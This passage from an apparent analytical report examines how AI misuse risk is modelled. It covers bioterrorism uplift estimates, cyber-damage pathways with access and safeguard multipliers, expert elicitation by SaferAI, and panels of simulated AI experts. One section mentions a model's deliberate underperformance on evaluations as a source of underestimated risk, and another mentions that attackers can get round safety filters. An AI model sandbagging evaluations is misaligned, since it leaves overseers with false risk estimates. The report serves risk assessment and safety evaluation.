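In his simulation, the yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic rises from 0.15% before the change (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% afterwards (0.15% to about 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). The intervals before and after the change overlap heavily. The central figures are medians from a simulation with skewed inputs, so they don't exactly match the product of the values in the table.

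In a further variant, AI also helps identify a virus that could cause a pandemic, so Righetti raises E from 20% to 30% and D from 2.5 million deaths to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly further, to 1.3% (0.17% to 15%), but expected deaths reach about 52,000 a year (4,000 to 985,000). The shares in the table stay the same because he changes E and D equally for every population.

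Six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong track records, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median for the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. The experts disagreed with Righetti more about the number of capable people. Their median after the change was 350,000, while his was 981,000. All the reviewers had read a draft with his estimates, so their broad agreement with him is not independent support.

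### Who makes the attempts

Before the change, biology PhDs make about three-quarters of the capable attempts, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model. Afterwards they make about a fifth, and STEM graduates make three-fifths. Righetti's values of O for people without PhDs vary across the report from 26% to 50%. At 50%, the PhDs' share falls from 60% to 12%, so the reversal doesn't depend on which value is right.

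This affects which evaluation is worth running. At the starting values, a given relative uplift matters most among experts. If AI made STEM graduates 1.4 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and changed nothing else, capable attempts would rise by about 8%. The same uplift among PhDs would raise them by about 30%. (The 1.4 is only illustrative here, since Hong and colleagues estimated it for novices and single tasks.) The pattern reverses for a given rise in percentage points. Ten extra points among STEM graduates nearly triple the number of capable attempts, while ten among PhDs add only 37%, because there are so few PhDs. Readers can therefore focus on different users depending on whether a report expresses uplift as a ratio or in percentage points.

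The threshold trial would cover only STEM graduates, but much of the increase in Righetti's estimate comes from other assumptions. If the ten-point uplift for STEM graduates is the only change, the chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to about 0.47% a year, using the central values in the table. The full set of changes raises it to about 1.1%. Roughly two-thirds of the increase therefore depends on his judgement that AI would also double the PhDs' success rate, raise everyone else's tenfold and make people without PhDs twice as willing to try. These guesses are reasonable, but someone who reads "a ten-point uplift means a 1% yearly risk" will think the trial's findings cover people who weren't in it.

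The laboratory trial suggests that mid-2025 models, used over eight weeks by people like its participants, probably fell short of the threshold. The participants were fairly similar to Righetti's STEM graduates, and a ten-point rise on the trial's main measure lies above the top of the interval. The tasks were also easier than the threshold requires, since participants practised the steps separately and never had to combine them.

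### Intent and persistence

The PhDs' large share at the start depends on an assumption about intent that no trial can test. Righetti assumes that a capable PhD is ten times as likely to try as a capable STEM graduate and thirty times as likely as anyone else. He argues that experts are more aware of the option and have better odds of success. Reviewers disagreed in both directions, and some thought people with technical degrees were less prone to extremism. If every capable person were equally likely to try, the PhDs' share before the change would be about 16% instead of 74%. Novices would then already dominate before the change, so there would be no reversal.

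Intent also affects skill within each group. The STEM graduates in a trial are volunteers who were willing to spend eight weeks in a laboratory. People who plan mass murder are a tiny and unusual part of the population. Righetti cites research on lone-actor terrorism which finds that many of them are incompetent, but others may be exceptionally driven. An estimate of L from ordinary volunteers could therefore be too high or too low for them.

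The two populations also differ in persistence. Righetti estimates that of attackers prepared to spend a month on such a project, about a third would last three months and only 8% would last a year. In a forecasting survey he used, the median respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months of effort but 7% after twelve. Most of the expected successes therefore came from the few who would keep going for at least a year. Hong and colleagues' participants had at most 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, and were paid to attend. Their trial therefore couldn't measure AI's effect on someone who works on the problem for a year. It is more informative about people who would otherwise give up early, and Righetti argues that AI would need to help many of them to raise the overall success rate by much.

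Counting attempts also means assuming that all users are equally dangerous once they succeed. Righetti uses the same E and D for every population, but some reviewers expected biologists' attacks to be far deadlier, one by a factor of 100 to 1,000. If they were even ten times deadlier, PhDs would account for about 97% of expected deaths before the change and 73% after it, and expected deaths would grow less than threefold instead of sevenfold. On that assumption, a developer that tested its model only on novices would be studying the group that makes most of the attempts but causes a minority of the harm.

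### When the user is the person at risk

So far the user has been a possible attacker, but in many conversations with AI the user is the person most likely to be harmed. Evaluations of these conversations also have to assume a particular kind of user. Advice on eating much less may be harmless for a healthy adult who wants to lose weight and dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A rater who sees only the model's answer has to imagine who is reading it, and will probably imagine a fairly typical person.

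*Safe for Whom?* (2025) compared safety scores from raters that were given the user's circumstances with scores from raters that were not. Raters without this information missed risks, and the gap in scores was significant, especially for highly vulnerable users. Safety scores also fell as the user's vulnerability rose. The raters were language models, so some of the gap may arise because models score every answer more harshly when told that the user is vulnerable. Comparing their scores with those of human raters would be a useful check.

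An average can hide the problem here too. Suppose 5% of users are highly vulnerable, and the answers they receive score 6 for safety on a seven-point scale when their vulnerability is ignored but 2 when it is taken into account. If the other users' scores stay the same, the overall average drops by only 0.2 points, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise.

*Safe for Whom?* tested whether vulnerable users get safer answers when they mention their circumstances, by adding realistic amounts of personal context to the user's message. Scores for highly vulnerable users improved slightly, but the gap did not close, so most of the risk that the better-informed raters had identified may well have remained. The researchers therefore recommend reporting results separately by level of vulnerability and giving raters the user's context even when the model doesn't have it.

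## By which routes a capability leads to harm

Even a capable and determined user must gain access to the model and then overcome any remaining barriers to harming someone with its help. An exposure pathway includes both steps. Access depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. If the developer offers the model as a public online service, it can refuse dangerous requests and monitor for misuse. The developer can also restrict the service to vetted customers or keep the model for its own staff.

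### Required steps and alternative routes

If an attack needs every step to work, its chance of success is the product of each step's chance of working, given that the earlier steps worked. An attacker with two independent routes, either of which is enough, fails only if both fail.

Every step required: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Either route enough: P = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of getting into a network by phishing, then a 50% chance of taking control of it, and then a 50% chance of extracting money. The attack succeeds 2.5% of the time. A careful study might show that the chance for phishing lies between 8% and 12%, which would put the attack's success rate between 2% and 3%. But suppose attackers can also buy stolen passwords, which get them in 30% of the time. Their chance of getting in is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%, and the attack succeeds about 9% of the time.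 Including the second route changes the estimate far more than refining the figure for phishing does.

In general, adding a route with probability q to a step with probability p multiplies the success rate by 1 + q(1 − p)/p. The factor is 3.7 here, but it would be only 1.03 if phishing already worked 90% of the time. A missing route therefore matters most at the step that looks hardest, which is also the step most likely to reassure an analyst.

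The formula assumes that attackers can try both routes and that no single defence blocks both. If phishing worked only against firms where stolen passwords would have worked anyway, the chance of getting in would be 30%. The attack would then succeed 7.5% of the time, which is still three times the original figure.

Computer worms are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) argues that the hardest step in making a highly damaging worm is developing an "elite exploit", which takes over widely used software without the victim doing anything. Few attackers can do this. But in April 2017 the Shadow Brokers group published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms. Halstead and Righetti estimate that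 WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. An analyst who had estimated only how many attackers could develop such an exploit would have missed the possibility that attackers would use exploits someone else had developed.

The speed of those attacks also suggests that the other steps were comparatively easy. A test of exploit development is therefore much more informative about this threat than a test of the easier steps. If a step succeeds with probability p, making it certain to succeed multiplies the overall success rate by 1/p, so improving a step that already works 80% of the time can raise the overall rate by at most a quarter.

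### Ten pathways for cyber damage

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used a model of this kind to look for minimum thresholds that the leading AI companies could share. The companies' own thresholds are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to added harm, OpenAI's refers to what the model can do, and Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold when they wrote. To translate between capability and harm, they add up the difference that AI makes on each pathway j:

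added harm = Σⱼ (Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ with AI − Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ without AI)

N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability of success and h the harm per success. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and this starting estimate is divided among ten pathways.

Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million phishing attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They then assume that a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview adds 20% more attempts, of which 12% succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion. They describe all these values as their own illustrative assumptions and warn against using them for release decisions without independent validation.

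The table groups the ten pathways by the attacker's skill. The last column shows the added harm with public access, times the multiplier for a service open only to vetted users.

| Attackers | Pathways | Harm without AI | Added harm, public access | Multiplier, vetted users only | Added harm, vetted users only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (least skilled) | Phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion | 0.001 | $26 million |
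| Tier 2 | Email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion | 0.005 | $116 million |
| Tier 3 | Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $150 billion | $18.0 billion | 0.009 | $162 million |
| Tier 4 | Newly found software flaws, attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion | 0.045 | $11 million |
| Tier 5 (states) | Critical infrastructure, national systems | $30 billion | Under $0.1 billion | 0.090 | $1 million |
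| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion | | $0.32 billion |

The evaluation affects only the third row. Anterola and colleagues set its success rate at 60% because Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts. For GPT-5.5 they use the rate OpenAI published with the model, 2 in 10, which gives a total of $55.9 billion. For a model that never finished the attack, the total would still be $49.9 billion. Almost three-quarters of the Mythos Preview estimate therefore comes from an assumption unrelated to the test result, namely that AI adds 10% to 20% more attacks by less skilled criminals.

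The division of the $500 billion among the ten rows affects the estimate of added harm about as much as the test does. The rows were chosen to add up to the total, and the large share for unskilled attackers is an acknowledged modelling choice. If $50 billion of the phishing damage belonged under critical infrastructure instead, the added harm would fall by about $12 billion, the same reduction as replacing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5.

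The calculation also applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, not to those of existing attackers. If existing attackers in the first three tiers also used the model and reached the same rates, the added harm in those tiers would be about $164 billion instead of $68 billion. However, adding up pathways can overstate the harm by counting the same damage twice, because criminals may use passwords stolen in one pathway to launch ransomware in another. Anterola and colleagues treat the pathways as separate for simplicity and suggest a diagram of their dependencies as a later improvement.

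### Two estimates of one probability

The 60% success rate has a rival within the same paper. Anterola and colleagues also break the tier 3 attack into required steps, with probabilities borrowed from the ransomware scenario for small firms that Murray and colleagues modelled:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084

They regard 0.60 and 0.084 as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. Part of the gap arises because AISI's test starts with the attacker already inside the network, whereas the product, 0.084, includes the chance of getting in as its first factor. Without that factor the product is 0.14, and the gap shrinks to about fourfold. The test network also had no active defenders, which could account for some of the rest.

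Anterola and colleagues checked how much the product depends on moving through the network and getting data out, two steps that AISI's test suggests are bottlenecks. When they varied both over plausible ranges, the product stayed between about 0.05 and 0.12, far below 0.60. Better estimates of the two steps would therefore not settle which approach is right.

### What restricting access changes

To compare ways of releasing a model, Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm on each pathway by an exposure multiplier, set at 1 for public access. They break it down as follows:

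s = A × C × T × D + L

A is attackers' access, C is the capability that remains after safeguards, T is how much attackers can use the model, D is the chance that nobody detects them, and L is leakage, for instance through theft of the model. An attacker needs all of the first four, so a strong barrier at any one of them reduces their product. Leakage is a separate route, so if L were 0.01, even perfect vetting could not bring exposure below 1% of the public level.

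In the estimate, open weights have a multiplier of 2, which doubles the added harm to $135.8 billion. A public service with stronger safety filters has multipliers between 0.45 and 0.60, which lower the total to $39.3 billion. Restricting the service to vetted users reduces the total to $0.32 billion, and restricting it to internal use reduces it to less than $0.01 billion.

The choice between open weights and vetted access changes the result by a factor of more than 400. Replacing the 60% success rate with 8.4% would lower the public-access total by less than a quarter, to about $52 billion. Both comparisons use assumed numbers, but the multipliers have less support. Anterola and colleagues cite no source for them and say that independent auditors would have to measure how often vetting and monitoring fail.

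Restricting access also shifts the added harm toward more skilled attackers. The least skilled tier causes 39% of the added harm with public access but 8% with vetted access, while tier 3's share rises from 27% to 51%. The shares change because Anterola and colleagues assume that unskilled criminals rarely pass identity checks, while skilled ones can use front companies or stolen accounts. A developer that tests only novices would therefore learn more about the risk of a public release than of a restricted one.

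The multipliers for safety filters are harder to defend. They fall from 0.60 for the least skilled attackers to 0.45 for states, which implies that filters hinder states more. But respondents in Halstead and Righetti's survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters expected safeguards to affect mainly less skilled attackers, and thought sophisticated ones could probably get round them. A state has more ways to evade filters, though filters might block advanced requests more often. Reversing the multipliers would lower the total only to about $34 billion, because states contribute little to it.

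That survey's default scenario was a model released with open weights and no safeguards. The median expert and the median forecaster both expected the risk from worms to be lower if the model were offered as a safeguarded service, or if vetted defenders got it four months before its weights became public. Respondents disagreed widely about the size of both effects, and several doubted that four months would be long enough. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, so the survey can support the direction of the effects but not a precise multiplier.

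### How well the conclusions hold up

Anterola and colleagues compare their totals with the $1 billion figure in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. They use it only as a rough reference because the law applies it to a single incident, whereas their totals cover millions of mostly small crimes over a year.

Anterola and colleagues' main sensitivity check varies the global baseline from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, public access adds $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion in harm, always more than the $1 billion reference. Vetted access adds only $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion. But if the multipliers for vetted users are only about three times too low, the central estimate for vetted access passes $1 billion. They therefore call the vetted-access result an audit target, and make strong claims only about public access.

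The check is also limited because changing the baseline scales every pathway by the same amount. It cannot show what would happen if the damage came from different pathways or if AI added fewer attacks than assumed.

The model includes only the help that AI gives attackers, although AI can also filter phishing emails and find software flaws before criminals do. This omission makes the estimate too high. If defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm in the two least skilled tiers, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If it cancelled all of the added harm in those tiers, about $18 billion would remain. Anterola and colleagues point out that another assumption could make the estimate too low. They treat extra attacks as a fixed percentage of present attacks, but autonomous AI might let one person launch vastly more.

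These checks were run one at a time. Combining the lowest baseline, the 8.4% success rate and complete cancellation of harm in the two least skilled tiers gives about $0.55 billion, which is below the reference even for public access. But complete cancellation is an extreme assumption about defence, and cancelling 75% of the harm in those tiers instead would leave about $3 billion.

The proposed cyber threshold doesn't use the dollar figures. It would require stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate on "The Last Ones" is distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. The test is whether the lower end of an exact confidence interval is above zero. This is meant to keep one lucky run from triggering the threshold, but a single completion is always enough to pass the test. With 1 completion in 10 attempts, for example, the lower end is about 0.25%. A developer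 that runs more attempts is therefore more likely to trigger the threshold.

### What counts as harm

The $500 billion baseline is uncertain, and it also depends on what it is defined to include. Lukosiute and colleagues scaled up a UK survey of businesses and a US survey of individuals, then added global spending on cybersecurity. This gave about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs for businesses, and $100 billion in further defence spending. Their 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

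Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the global estimate. The total rose to $20.9 billion in 2025, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). The FBI figure and the global estimate measure different things, so the thirtyfold gap between them does not show uncertainty about a single quantity. The FBI counts losses that victims report to a US agency, mostly money that went directly to criminals. If a quarter of the estimated global damage, $125 billion, falls on the United States, that share is still about 7.5 times the losses reported in 2024. Unreported crime, clean-up costs and defence spending could all contribute to the difference.

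Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure of $16.6 billion as a lower bound and use a global estimate of $500 billion as the baseline. This choice would matter greatly if a regulator based a limit on it. With the $500 billion baseline, safeguards must cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep added harm below $1 billion. With $16.6 billion and the same percentages, public access adds about $2.3 billion in harm, so cutting exposure to 44% would be enough. Across the 90% interval for the global estimate, the required level ranges only from 0.7% to 7.4%.

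The larger figure is still incomplete. Lukosiute and colleagues leave out what they call indirect costs, including stolen intellectual property, interrupted business and deaths. If an attack shut down a hospital and killed patients, the total would include the ransom and repair bills but not the deaths. The estimate does include fraud in which nobody breaks into a computer, so a model's hacking ability may have no effect on part of it. It also includes defence spending, which Anterola and colleagues divide among the pathways as if successful attacks had caused it.

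Damage at the $1 billion limit would also raise global damage by only 0.2% over this baseline, and Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to reveal AI-driven increases directly. A regulator therefore could not use total losses to check afterwards whether a release had crossed the limit.

### The whole-chain argument in biology

In biology, the dispute over pathways began because most evaluations tested only whether AI could help people find information or make plans. These steps come early in the chain, and an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) argued that researchers should study the whole chain, from intention to the release of a live pathogen.

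The evidence available at the time gave little sign of uplift, even at the early steps. In a RAND exercise with 45 participants, teams with a language model and the internet did not write significantly better attack plans than teams with the internet alone. OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift among 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 undergraduates. An earlier exercise with students had produced a more alarming result, but it had no internet-only group for comparison. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 posed no immediate risk, but warned against dismissing the risk from later models.

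Peppin and colleagues make a sound case for looking at the whole chain, but the difficulty of later steps is less reassuring than it may seem. Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of making a workable plan and a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the remaining steps. If AI raises the first figure to 80%, the overall probability rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 12,500. That is still small, but it is four times higher, which may matter for an attack that could kill millions. The later steps would cancel this increase only if the people who needed AI to make a plan were also the people who would fail in the laboratory. That is plausible, but Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that linked access to information with the later steps.

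Later trials made the finding about information out of date, but their results fit Peppin and colleagues' argument about the chain. Novices using mid-2025 models gained a great deal on computer-based tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study, but showed no clear gain in laboratory work in Hong and colleagues' trial.

The later steps may become easier. Anterola and colleagues cite AI systems that help non-experts design gene-editing experiments and others that guide laboratory work as it happens, though none of this research demonstrates a complete attack. They also summarise trials by Anthropic in which help from Claude Opus 4 raised scores for written protocols 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. Since Anthropic reported no confidence intervals and the samples were small, these results don't establish a trend in either direction.

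A chain made only of required steps can also understate the risk. Anterola and colleagues note that attackers may have several ways to acquire a pathogen and several ways to spread it. If each step has one route that works 10% of the time, an attacker completes both steps 1% of the time. With three independent routes at each step, the figure is about 7%. Experts disagree about whether real routes are independent, or even open to the same attacker, and Anterola and colleagues do not claim to settle the question.

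Anterola and colleagues found the biological evidence too thin for a numerical threshold. In cybercrime, analysts can compare estimates with recorded attacks and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts, the success rate and the deaths per success are all hypothetical. Righetti estimated comparable quantities in his model of bioterrorism, but his estimates rest heavily on judgement and can't be tested against past attacks. Biology also has no counterpart to "The Last Ones", a test that covers the whole chain, still leaves room for models to improve, and has support from several organisations. Anterola and colleagues therefore specify only what a threshold would need. Its central input would be expert estimates, with stated uncertainty, of how much AI helps people acquire, prepare and deliver a pathogen, and they found no published set of such estimates.

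## Uncertainty in parameter values within one scenario

Even in cybercrime, there are no records of how many extra attacks follow when an AI model's benchmark score rises, so SaferAI relied on expert judgement. Its human experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Because the scenario was fixed, any range around the final estimate should come only from uncertainty about the parameter values.

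### What SaferAI asked its experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten parameters, such as the number of attackers and the size of the ransom, at five levels of AI capability. A benchmark task defined each level. The experts had to assume that the AI could solve that task more than 90% of the time, could solve every easier task, and would usually fail at harder ones. Each expert therefore gave 50 sets of estimates per round.

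For each set, the expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence (from 50% to 100%) that the true value lay within that range. This format comes from the IDEA protocol, a standard procedure for collecting expert estimates that is designed to reduce overconfidence. The confidence figure matters because a range of 20% to 60% is a much stronger claim from an expert who is 90% sure of it than from one who is 60% sure.

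The experts then discussed their answers and reasons in an online meeting run by experienced forecasters. They did not have to agree, and afterwards each of them privately gave a second estimate, which SaferAI used.

The experts also received SaferAI's estimate of each parameter's value without AI, and some of these baselines were very uncertain. Murray and colleagues gave a best guess of 50% for the chance that attackers succeed in running malicious code on a small firm's computers, with a range of 20% to 90%, and warned that the source material was weak.

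To find out whether a reviewer would notice a bad baseline, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model and sent it to an expert, after warning him that some values might be false. He objected to all three. But when he reviewed the one they had raised from 50% to 85%, he called the numbers "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. That may have been his own opinion, or the false number may have raised his estimate. A reviewer without the warning might well have accepted it.

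### From a range to an average

The next step is to turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For probabilities, SaferAI used beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. For quantities such as attacks per year, it used the PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The value of m is the expert's best guess. Usually, a is below the expert's lowest plausible value and b is above the highest, because an expert who is 80% sure of a range leaves a 20% chance that the true value is outside it.

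Suppose the distribution for yearly attacks per criminal group has a minimum of 1, a best guess of 2 and a maximum of 15. The mean is 4, twice the best guess, because the long upper tail raises it. If the maximum drops to 5, the mean falls to 2.33 although the best guess is still 2.

This is how a model can make AI seem to reduce risk even though nobody believes it does. In the last row of the table, an expert expects AI to increase attacks and raises the best guess from 2 to 2.5, but also narrows the range.

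| Estimate | Minimum | Best guess | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 2 | 15 | 4.00 |
| With AI, same best guess, narrower range | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.33 |
| With AI, higher best guess, narrower range | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.67 |

The mean has fallen by a third, even though the best guess has risen by a quarter. If three parameters in the equation change in this way, expected damage falls by about 70%. This kind of narrowing contributed to both apparent falls in risk among SaferAI's scenarios.

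Such a narrow range for the number of attacks with AI is suspicious. That number depends on the number without AI and on how much AI changes it, so someone who is very unsure of the number without AI can hardly be more certain of the number with AI. One remedy would be to ask experts only for the ratio of attacks with AI to attacks without AI, and to multiply the whole baseline distribution by that ratio. Both distributions would then have the long tail.

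### A simulation with one loop

SaferAI combined the distributions using Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random sampling). For each draw, the computer picks one expert at random, samples one value for each parameter from that expert's distributions, and calculates the expected yearly damage.

For the small firms in the invented example, one draw might be 1,200 attempts, an 18% chance of success and $25,000 of damage per success, which comes to $5.4 million. The next might be 800 attempts, a 12% chance and $15,000 per success, which comes to $1.44 million. After 10,000 draws, the analyst sorts the results, and the middle 9,000 give a 90% interval.

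Multiplying the best guesses would be quicker but can be badly wrong. If three independent quantities each have the first distribution in the table, their best guesses multiply to 8, but the mean of their product is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Multiplying the three maximums gives 3,375, which is also a poor upper limit because the product reaches it only if all three quantities are at their highest at once.

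The simulation has a single loop because each draw ends with an expected damage figure and doesn't go on to simulate which attacks succeed in a particular year.

### Errors that run through every step

A ransomware attack has many required steps, so a small error repeated in each step's estimated success rate becomes a large error in the estimate for the whole attack. Few experts could justify choosing 80% over 90% for any one step. If ten steps each succeed 80% of the time, the attack succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107. At 90% per step, the probability is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, more than three times as high.

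Errors in opposite directions change the product much less than errors in the same direction. If the true probability of each of the ten steps is 80%, and an analyst puts five at 90% and five at 70%, the estimated product is 0.099, close to the correct 0.107. The error in the product therefore depends heavily on whether an expert who overestimates one step is likely to overestimate the others.

SaferAI's simulation allows for this by taking all the values in a draw from the same expert. Suppose one expert gives each of ten steps an 80% probability and another gives each 90%. Using one expert per draw produces an overall probability of 0.107 half the time and 0.349 the other half, with a mean of 0.228. If the simulation instead picked an expert at random for each step, about two-thirds of the results would lie between 0.17 and 0.22, and the mean estimated risk would fall to 0.197. The interval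 would then reflect almost none of the disagreement between the two experts.

This solves only part of the problem, because a single expert's doubts about different steps can also be correlated. An expert may think that every step is 80% likely to succeed if the AI is as capable as its benchmark score suggests, and 90% likely if the evaluators failed to elicit its full ability. After the simulation picks that expert and a benchmark score, it draws each step's probability separately, so the results again cluster in the middle. Murray and colleagues expect that evaluators' failure to elicit a model's abilities, or a model's deliberate underperformance, would matter more than any other parameter if they included it, because it would make the estimates from all of their risk models too low at once.

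### Where the experts disagreed

The nine experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, so an estimate of 50% can at most double, while an expert can multiply the number of attackers by ten or a hundred. Murray and colleagues also found that disagreement over quantities grew as the benchmark task became harder, while disagreement over probabilities stayed about the same.

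Two experts' answers looked odd. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate at every capability level for one parameter. The experts also differed in whether they widened their ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. Across experts, the correlation between range width and this distance averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8. A low correlation suggests that an expert isn't adjusting for disagreement, but it doesn't show who is right, because the whole group could be wrong.

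In the human experts' results, the mean total damage was higher than at least three-quarters of the draws, so a small share of very high draws accounted for much of it. If eight experts think AI will double the damage and a ninth thinks it will multiply it by 50, the mean is a 7.3-fold increase, but without the ninth expert it would be twofold. Nine of the 43 people invited took part, so the result could depend heavily on who agreed.

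Adding experts would make the average depend less on any one of them, but it wouldn't necessarily narrow the interval the way adding participants to a trial would. SaferAI's interval includes the experts' disagreement, so a hundred experts who disagreed as much as these nine would produce an interval about as wide.

### Simulated experts

SaferAI could not collect the thousands of estimates it needed from people, so it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate the experts in the other scenarios. In the small-firm ransomware scenario, which has both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones, and total uplift sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

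Those findings are consistent because the equation multiplies several quantities. If two of them are 70% too low, the result is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the correct value, about an elevenfold difference, even when every probability matches. Good agreement on most parameters is therefore weak evidence that the result is accurate if the remaining few are quantities.

The simulated experts also sometimes estimated a lower uplift for a harder task, which is inconsistent because the AI in the question is assumed to be able to do all the easier tasks too. The human experts were more consistent, but they saw all five tasks together, which may have led them to give higher estimates for harder tasks.

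A later study suggests that this bias depends on the AI model, so scaling the simulated quantities up may not correct it. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) put the same ransomware questions to panels simulated with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Both panels were again close to the human experts on probabilities and further away on counts. But Opus 4.1 estimated more uplift at the higher capability levels, while GPT-5.1 was more conservative.

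One gap came from a misreading of the question rather than a disagreement about values. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by victims who do pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the average over all victims, 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz restated the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every capability level. Opus 4.1's estimates started close to the human median but rose to 1.7 times that median at the top level.

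The same misreading might help explain SaferAI's result for ransomware against large firms, where low estimates of the ransom pulled expected damage below the baseline, but Lorenz and Fritz did not rerun that scenario. Their correction does show that wording the question better can remove some apparent parameter uncertainty.

Human panels also disagree with each other, so they are not a fixed standard. In an earlier SaferAI study, two groups of experts estimated the chance that criminals with AI help could develop malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one group. A gap of 16.6 points, such as that between 60% and 43.4%, changes the estimate for a single step by a factor of about 1.4. The same gap at each of five steps would change the overall result by a factor of about five.

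Lorenz and Fritz also tested simulated panels on questions with known answers, by hiding an AI system's benchmark score and asking for an estimate. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 correlated strongly with the true scores (0.91 to 0.98), but the stated ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Predicting a benchmark score from other systems' scores is far easier than predicting what criminals will do, so the ranges in a risk model could well be even less reliable.

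Agreement within a simulated panel is weak evidence of accuracy. In the ransomware exercise, simulated experts running on the same AI model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after seeing a summary of each other's views. The gap between AI models fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. An analyst who runs only one AI model will therefore see a narrow spread and miss most of the disagreement.

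### Scoring an AI model's instructions

Another method for a single scenario, from Kim and Potluri's *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), aims to estimate the casualties if a novice followed an AI model's instructions for a biological or chemical attack. Kim and Potluri treat each step in the instructions as a trial that either succeeds or fails, and estimate its chance of success automatically from similar text with known results. They multiply these probabilities together and weight the product by the casualties in past attacks. For a yearly figure, they also multiply by an assumed number of attempts.

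This method is much cheaper than a panel of experts, and analysts can repeat it for each new model. But the simulation uses a fixed probability for each step, so running more trials makes the average more stable without reducing uncertainty about those probabilities. Two annotators with PhDs also rated the same instructions. Their estimate was close to the automatic one for one type of weapon (0.5% against 0.82%) but about 14 times as high for another (16.5% against 1.18%).

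Kim and Potluri describe the framework as robust because a deviation of about 10% in the step probabilities causes an error of only about 1% in the score. Their derivation applies when the step probabilities vary around an average that the analyst has estimated correctly, so that overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel. Even then, the error grows with the number of steps and is about 5% for ten steps that each deviate by 10%. If all ten estimates are 10% too high, the score is too high by a factor of 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the score an order-of-magnitude estimate, which is a fairer description.

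The yearly figure depends even more on the scenario. Kim and Potluri use 30 attempts a year, the number of mass murders they take from FBI data for 2017. This assumes that as many people would attempt such an attack with AI instructions as now commit mass murder by any means. If only one in a hundred of them would, the yearly score falls by a factor of 100. The method also assumes that attackers can't check facts or ask follow-up questions. Finally, it assumes that correct information is enough, which the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives reason to doubt.

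### What the interval leaves fixed

An analyst could avoid this multiplication by asking experts for the final number directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters in this way. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

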